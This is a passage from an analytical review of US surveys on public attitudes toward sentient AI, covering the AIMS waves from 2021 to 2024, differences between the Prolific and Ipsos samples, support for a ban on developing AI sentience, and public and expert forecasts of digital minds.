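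The press release used the higher figure, rounded to 69%. That figure is about 12 points above the 57.7% from 2021, but roughly two thirds of the difference comes from switching questionnaires rather than a rise in support.

This gap also complicates the comparison between the ten statements with and without the word "sentient". Agreement was 3 to 19 points higher with the word, but a questionnaire about danger may make people less generous toward AIs whatever the wording. If the questionnaire alone can move answers by eight points, the smaller differences are weak evidence that the word matters. The larger differences, on respect and legal rights, are harder to explain this way. A better test would be to assign people at random to one wording or the other within a single survey.

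Changing the argument inside a question had less effect. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on some large AI systems. The supplement included two versions of a question about the pause, copied from a YouGov poll. One version cited the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69.1% supported a pause. The other cited critics who expected "enormous social and economic benefits" from AI research, and 65.9% supported a pause.

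Support for a pause therefore seems fairly firm, at least when people see a one-sentence argument against it. But both versions mentioned the open letter, described a temporary measure affecting "some kinds of AI development", and appeared in a questionnaire with many questions about AI risk. If the same people answered both, some may also have wanted to keep their answers consistent.

### Risk, trust and regulation

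Many respondents wanted limits on AI and had little faith in the people building it. In the press release, the Sentience Institute reported that 23% trusted the creators of large language models to put safety ahead of profits, and 27% trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. It also reported that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Respondents had little trust in governments' role in AI, yet they favored government regulation. These views can be consistent, since someone can think a regulator mediocre and still prefer it to none.

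Respondents also had positive feelings about AI, the strongest of which were excitement and awe. Pauketat and colleagues took this to mean that people wanted development to slow down but not stop.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as an existential risk also tended to feel threatened by it and to favor bans. People who attributed more of a mind to language models tended to trust AIs more and to care more about how AIs are treated. The two sets of attitudes were negatively correlated, whereas acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, would have produced a positive correlation.

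Pauketat and colleagues described this as a possible trade-off, in which warnings about AI might reduce concern for AIs, and wrote that each wave of AIMS had linked growing caution to declining moral consideration. That claim is too strong for 2021, when caution and moral consideration were uncorrelated. The supplement gives better evidence, though most of its statements about treatment referred to AIs in general, without the word "sentient". A person who fears AI might refuse protection to an ordinary chatbot and still want to spare a machine that could suffer. The researchers called for experiments, since correlations can't show whether fear lowers concern, concern lowers fear, or something else affects both.

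### Suffering and minds in language models

Three statements in the supplement began "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". Most respondents agreed that, in that case, we must make sure we don't cause unnecessary suffering and must pay more attention to the models' welfare. About half agreed that we must respect the models' personhood.

People could agree with these statements without thinking that a language model could ever suffer. The first statement is also hard to reject because each person can decide what counts as "unnecessary". A factory farmer could agree with the same statement about pigs. The result on personhood is more surprising because personhood goes beyond preventing pain, but the survey didn't define the term, and people may have understood it as a stronger word for respect.

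Respondents also rated how far existing language models had each of 14 capacities. Factor analysis sorted these into three groups:

- thinking and relating to people, such as being rational, understanding human values and being friendly
- directing themselves, such as seeking power and deciding their own goals
- feeling, which consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions

Friendliness fell into the first group, with analytical thinking, rather than with feelings. People apparently regard a chatbot's friendliness as a skill and can call it friendly without assuming it has feelings. Self-awareness was tied about equally to the first two groups. Pauketat and colleagues worried that people might deny that systems like language models have experiences, and use that to exclude them from the moral circle.

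The paper also notes that the first group accounted for the most variation in the answers (39%, against 22% and 12%), and suggests that people may see digital minds as more cognitive than emotional. In the main survey, ratings were higher for analytical thinking than for feelings, which supports that view. But the percentages aren't evidence for it, because nine of the 14 capacities belonged mainly to the first group and only two to the third. Whatever people think about machines, a group with more questions will usually account for more of the variation.

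### When people expect sentient AI

The median forecast in 2023 was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. As in 2021, this median excludes people who thought it would never happen, so it does not describe the typical American. In the supplement, the median forecasts were two years for artificial general intelligence and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. The team deliberately left these three terms undefined. Researchers commonly use "general intelligence" for AI that at least matches humans across most tasks, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. Many people were probably reacting to how the terms sounded.

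In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues give the 2021 median as ten years, which would make the forecast five years shorter. The same passage gives the reduction as three years, and both can't be right unless the figures refer to different calculations. The report also calls the change statistically insignificant, but the press release mentions "significantly shorter timelines" on two questions. One of those questions may be the estimated chance of sentient AI within 100 years, which rose significantly but is not a forecast of a date.

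A small shift in opinion could also explain the median's drop from ten years to five. People tend to guess round numbers of years, so the median can jump from ten to five when only a few people in the middle change their answers.

The only wording change in the main survey, which swapped the codes for "never" and "already", affected this question. In 2021, the calculation excluded anyone who typed 0 to mean "already", which removed very short forecasts and raised the median. In 2023, people who typed 0 to mean "no chance" counted as believing that sentient AI already existed, which lowered the median. Both mistakes would make forecasts seem to have shortened even if nobody's expectations had changed. The number of people who made them is unknown, but about a fifth of respondents in each wave believed that some AI was already sentient, so the first mistake alone could have affected a sizable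 group.

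## The 2024 survey: how much depends on who is asked

In the third wave of AIMS, in November and December 2024, two groups of US adults answered the same questions. One was the usual census-matched sample of 1,099 people recruited by Ipsos and other panels. The other was 1,510 users of Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two groups' answers.

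Researchers like Prolific because it is fast and fairly cheap. Prolific's website quotes Pauketat praising how it vets participants and saying that studies typically finish within 24 hours. In a comment under the forum copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, a team member estimated that Ipsos costs 40–50% more and takes perhaps twice as long. Much of the research on attitudes to digital minds therefore relies on Prolific, including some of the institute's own. If Prolific's users think differently about AI from other Americans, many published findings describe those users rather than Americans in general.

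### Who the two groups were

The team chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. The Ipsos quotas also covered region, education and income. The team weighted each sample only on the traits in its quotas, so the Prolific weights did not correct for education or income.

About 51% of the Prolific users had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. Even the Ipsos respondents were somewhat more educated than the country as a whole, where the figure is 32% after rescaling the census column in the 2026 report to 100%. The education percentages in that column add up to only 78%, probably because the total includes children. The Prolific users were also more liberal, and 36% were not religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample.

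Only 6% of the Prolific users reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the Ipsos sample and 39% in the census. This is surprising given the Prolific users' education. Perhaps some people reported their own income and others their household's.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has no experience with robots or AIs | 48% | 16% |
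| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Thinks some existing robot or AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Thinks none is | 45% | 64% |
| Thinks sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Supports a ban on developing AI sentience | 66% | 57% |

The last row is weighted and leaves out people with no opinion. The others are raw percentages.

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, far more than chance would produce. Many of these differences may be small, because with samples this large, a gap of about four percentage points is enough to be statistically significant.

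In 2021, people who often read or watched material about AI showed more moral consideration for it. The Prolific users had more exposure of this kind, yet they showed less moral concern, attributed less mind to current AIs and saw less threat from them. They were also more likely to think sentient AI is possible, but less likely to think it already exists. Perhaps people who use chatbots often are less impressed by them, though the survey can't show that.

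### Splitting the gap

To find out whether the groups' different backgrounds explained their different answers, Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. If men earn more than women and also have more years of work experience, the method estimates how much extra pay the additional experience would normally bring. It counts that amount as explained and the rest of the gap as unexplained.

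In AIMS, the attitude score takes the place of pay:

gap = sum of (effect of each trait × difference in that trait) + remainder

The "effect" is how much the score changes with one unit of the trait, averaged over the two samples. The "difference" is the Ipsos average minus the Prolific average.

On the AI Moral Concern index, which runs from 1 to 5, the Ipsos sample averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51, a gap of 0.43 points. On the scale for exposure to stories and information about AI, the averages were 1.43 and 1.90, a difference of −0.47. The published results imply that each additional point on this scale goes with about 0.083 points more moral concern. The difference in exposure therefore contributes 0.083 × (−0.47), or about −0.04 points, which is −9% of the gap.

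The minus sign means that exposure works against the gap. By itself, it would have put the Prolific users slightly ahead. Other traits push the opposite way, and together all the measured traits explain 4.3% of the gap:

0.43 × 0.043 ≈ 0.02 points

The other 0.41 points remain unexplained. The 4.3% is a net figure, and it is small because the influences of people's backgrounds on moral concern nearly cancel out.

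On the Mind Perception index, which runs from 0 to 100, the Ipsos sample scored 5.0 points higher than the Prolific sample. Based on measured traits alone, the Prolific users should have scored 2.2 points higher, so the explained share of the gap is −44%. The unexplained remainder is 7.2 points (5.0 + 2.2), or 144% of the gap. The next table converts the published percentages into points for all six indices.

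| Index | Ipsos | Prolific | Gap | From measured traits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Perception (0–100) | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −2.21 | 7.20 |
| AI Moral Concern (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| AS Treatment (1–7) | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| AS Caution (1–7) | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Pro-AS Activism (1–7) | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
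| Perceived Threat (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

Giving less weight to Prolific respondents with a lot of exposure to AI would make the sample more like the public in that respect, but it would also lower the sample's average for mind perception and move it further from the Ipsos result. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that demographic adjustments are unlikely to make the two samples' answers match.

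The remainder includes every influence missing from the model, such as why people join a survey platform or how carefully they read, and any trait that affects attitudes differently in the two groups. It therefore does not measure Prolific's effect on people's answers. A faulty income measure would also distort the split, since income alone contributes −31% for AS Treatment and −38% for Pro-AS Activism.

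### Which sample is closer to the public

The comparison shows that at least one of the samples gets attitudes wrong. The report's title suggests that it is Prolific's, but the comparison can't establish which. The Ipsos sample matches the census on more traits, which is a reason to trust it more, but its respondents also signed up for online panels and were not picked at random from the population.

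The decomposition weakens the case for preferring the Ipsos sample. Age, sex, income and the other measured traits explain so little of the gap that matching the census on them is weak evidence that a sample's attitudes are typical. In the forum discussion, the team declined to favor either sample and noted that online samples may have other, unmeasured biases.

The Ipsos figures are higher on all six indices, which is one reason to doubt them. In the 2023 supplement, people who felt threatened by AI tended to show less concern for it, yet the Ipsos sample scored higher on both threat and concern. This pattern would result if the Ipsos respondents were more inclined to agree with statements regardless of their content.

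Careless answering could also contribute. Someone who picks at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" will call an existing AI sentient a third of the time. But more than a quarter of the Ipsos respondents would have to answer at random for this alone to raise the figure from 11% to 17%, which seems too many for a survey with an attention check.

Survey companies differ in quality. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which around 16% of 400 responses from one company looked as though a chatbot might have written them. In tests, the study's detection tool correctly classified all 249 surveys of known origin. But Prolific built the tool and funded the study. The result is also not evidence that the AIMS panels had this problem in 2024.

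A random sample, for example one drawn from a list of home addresses, would better show which estimate is closer to the truth. Without one, it is safer to treat support for the ban as somewhere between 57% and 66%, and perhaps outside that range, than to rely on the usual margin of error of about plus or minus three points.

### The trend since 2021

In the Ipsos samples, support for banning the development of AI sentience rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Chance could explain much of each increase, but it is less likely to explain the whole rise of about eight points, which has a z-score of roughly 3.5.

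Pauketat and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about trends, and their own comparison gives good reason for it. Switching from Ipsos to Prolific changed the result by nine points, more than it had changed over three years. Ipsos draws on several panels, so a change in the mix of panels between waves could look like a change in public opinion. The choice of questionnaire matters about as much, since support was already 69.5% in the 2023 supplement.

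The share of respondents who believe some AI is already sentient has hardly changed. It was 18.1% in 2021, about 20% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, although the 2024 figure is unweighted. Ratings of AI's mental capacities rose after ChatGPT's release but may have since returned to their 2021 level. The four ratings from 2021 average about 45.5 out of 100, and the unweighted average for 2024 was 45.6.

The institute also ran a 2025 wave and another supplement, which Pauketat mentioned in January 2026 without giving results. A search in December 2026 found no published report of either.

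### What other surveys found

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults similar questions in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They recruited the sample on Prolific and called it nationally representative, but about 90% of respondents had tried a system such as ChatGPT. They asked about "subjective experience", meaning the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. This is broader than AIMS's definition of sentience, because it includes a system that could see but felt neither pleasure nor pain.

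The two surveys' results on a ban seem to differ sharply. The table also includes a national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Quinnipiac University Poll asked about powerful AI in general.

| Survey | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, late 2024 | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." | 66% (Ipsos) or 57% (Prolific) agreed, among those with an opinion |
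| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | "Governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience." | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | "AI developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience." | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" (one of four options) | 30% chose this |

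Much of the difference between the two surveys comes from their answer options. Dreksler and colleagues offered "neither agree nor disagree", which 21% chose for the government ban, and included those answers and the "don't know" answers when calculating percentages. AIMS has no middle option and counts only people who took a side. Calculated that way, support in the Dreksler survey rises to 43% for the government ban and 57% for developers never building such systems.

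The 57% equals the AIMS result from Prolific, but the exact match is partly luck, since people in the middle might not have split like everyone else if pressed. The 43% is still well below that. Many people apparently would rather nobody built such AIs but don't want governments to forbid it. The accompanying statements also differed. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven of fourteen statements, some of which proposed milder measures such as regulation, while AIMS respondents who wanted something done had fewer alternatives to a ban.

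The surveys' results are more similar on how such systems should be treated. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether "society should protect the welfare of the following groups for their own sake". For AI systems with subjective experience, 43% agreed and 32% disagreed, while about 91% agreed for animals and 49% for business corporations. When asked to assume that an AI system definitely had subjective experience, 48% agreed that it should have "protection under the law from harm and mistreatment", but only 36% agreed that it should have some civil and political rights. AIMS also found more support for protection than for rights, and far more concern for animals than for AIs.

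National polls about AI often cover topics other than sentience. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 33% of Americans believe AI can currently think better than the average person, while 29% believe it thinks worse and 25% see no difference. We can infer little from this about whether Americans think AI has feelings, since AIMS respondents rated AI much higher for analysis than for emotion. Quinnipiac found that 24% had "a lot of" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 23% trusted the creators of language models to put safety ahead of profits, so different pollsters get similar answers at least on distrust of the industry.

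### Forecasts by the public and by experts

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey was about "digital minds", defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports that the median expert put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

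The public seems less sure than the experts that sentient AI is possible in principle. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said that about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible. In AIMS, 35% of the Ipsos sample said that sentient AI is possible, 25% said it is not and 40% were unsure. These percentages are shares of people, whereas the experts' 90% is a probability. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance that sentient AI is possible might reasonably answer "not sure".

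The median AIMS forecast in 2023 was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, or about 2028, which seems much sooner than the experts expected. But the AIMS median excludes everyone who answered "never", and the experts were using a stricter definition, because Caviola and Saad counted only systems with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more.

Most of the gap disappears when the question is different. Dreksler and colleagues asked in what year the chance of an AI with subjective experience would reach 50%, and the median answer was 2050 among both the public and the study's 582 AI researchers. Respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made the dates earlier, and some may have chosen 2050 because it is a round number. But the public also gave a median chance of 60% by 2100, and AIMS respondents in 2021 gave an average chance of 60% for sentient AI within 100 years. People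 who guess a date five years away may not be confident that sentient AI will arrive then.

Neither expert group is a neutral benchmark. Only 6.2% of the AI researchers who received invitations took part, though the emails did not reveal that the survey was about subjective experience. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and warned that their sample probably includes too many people who consider the subject important.
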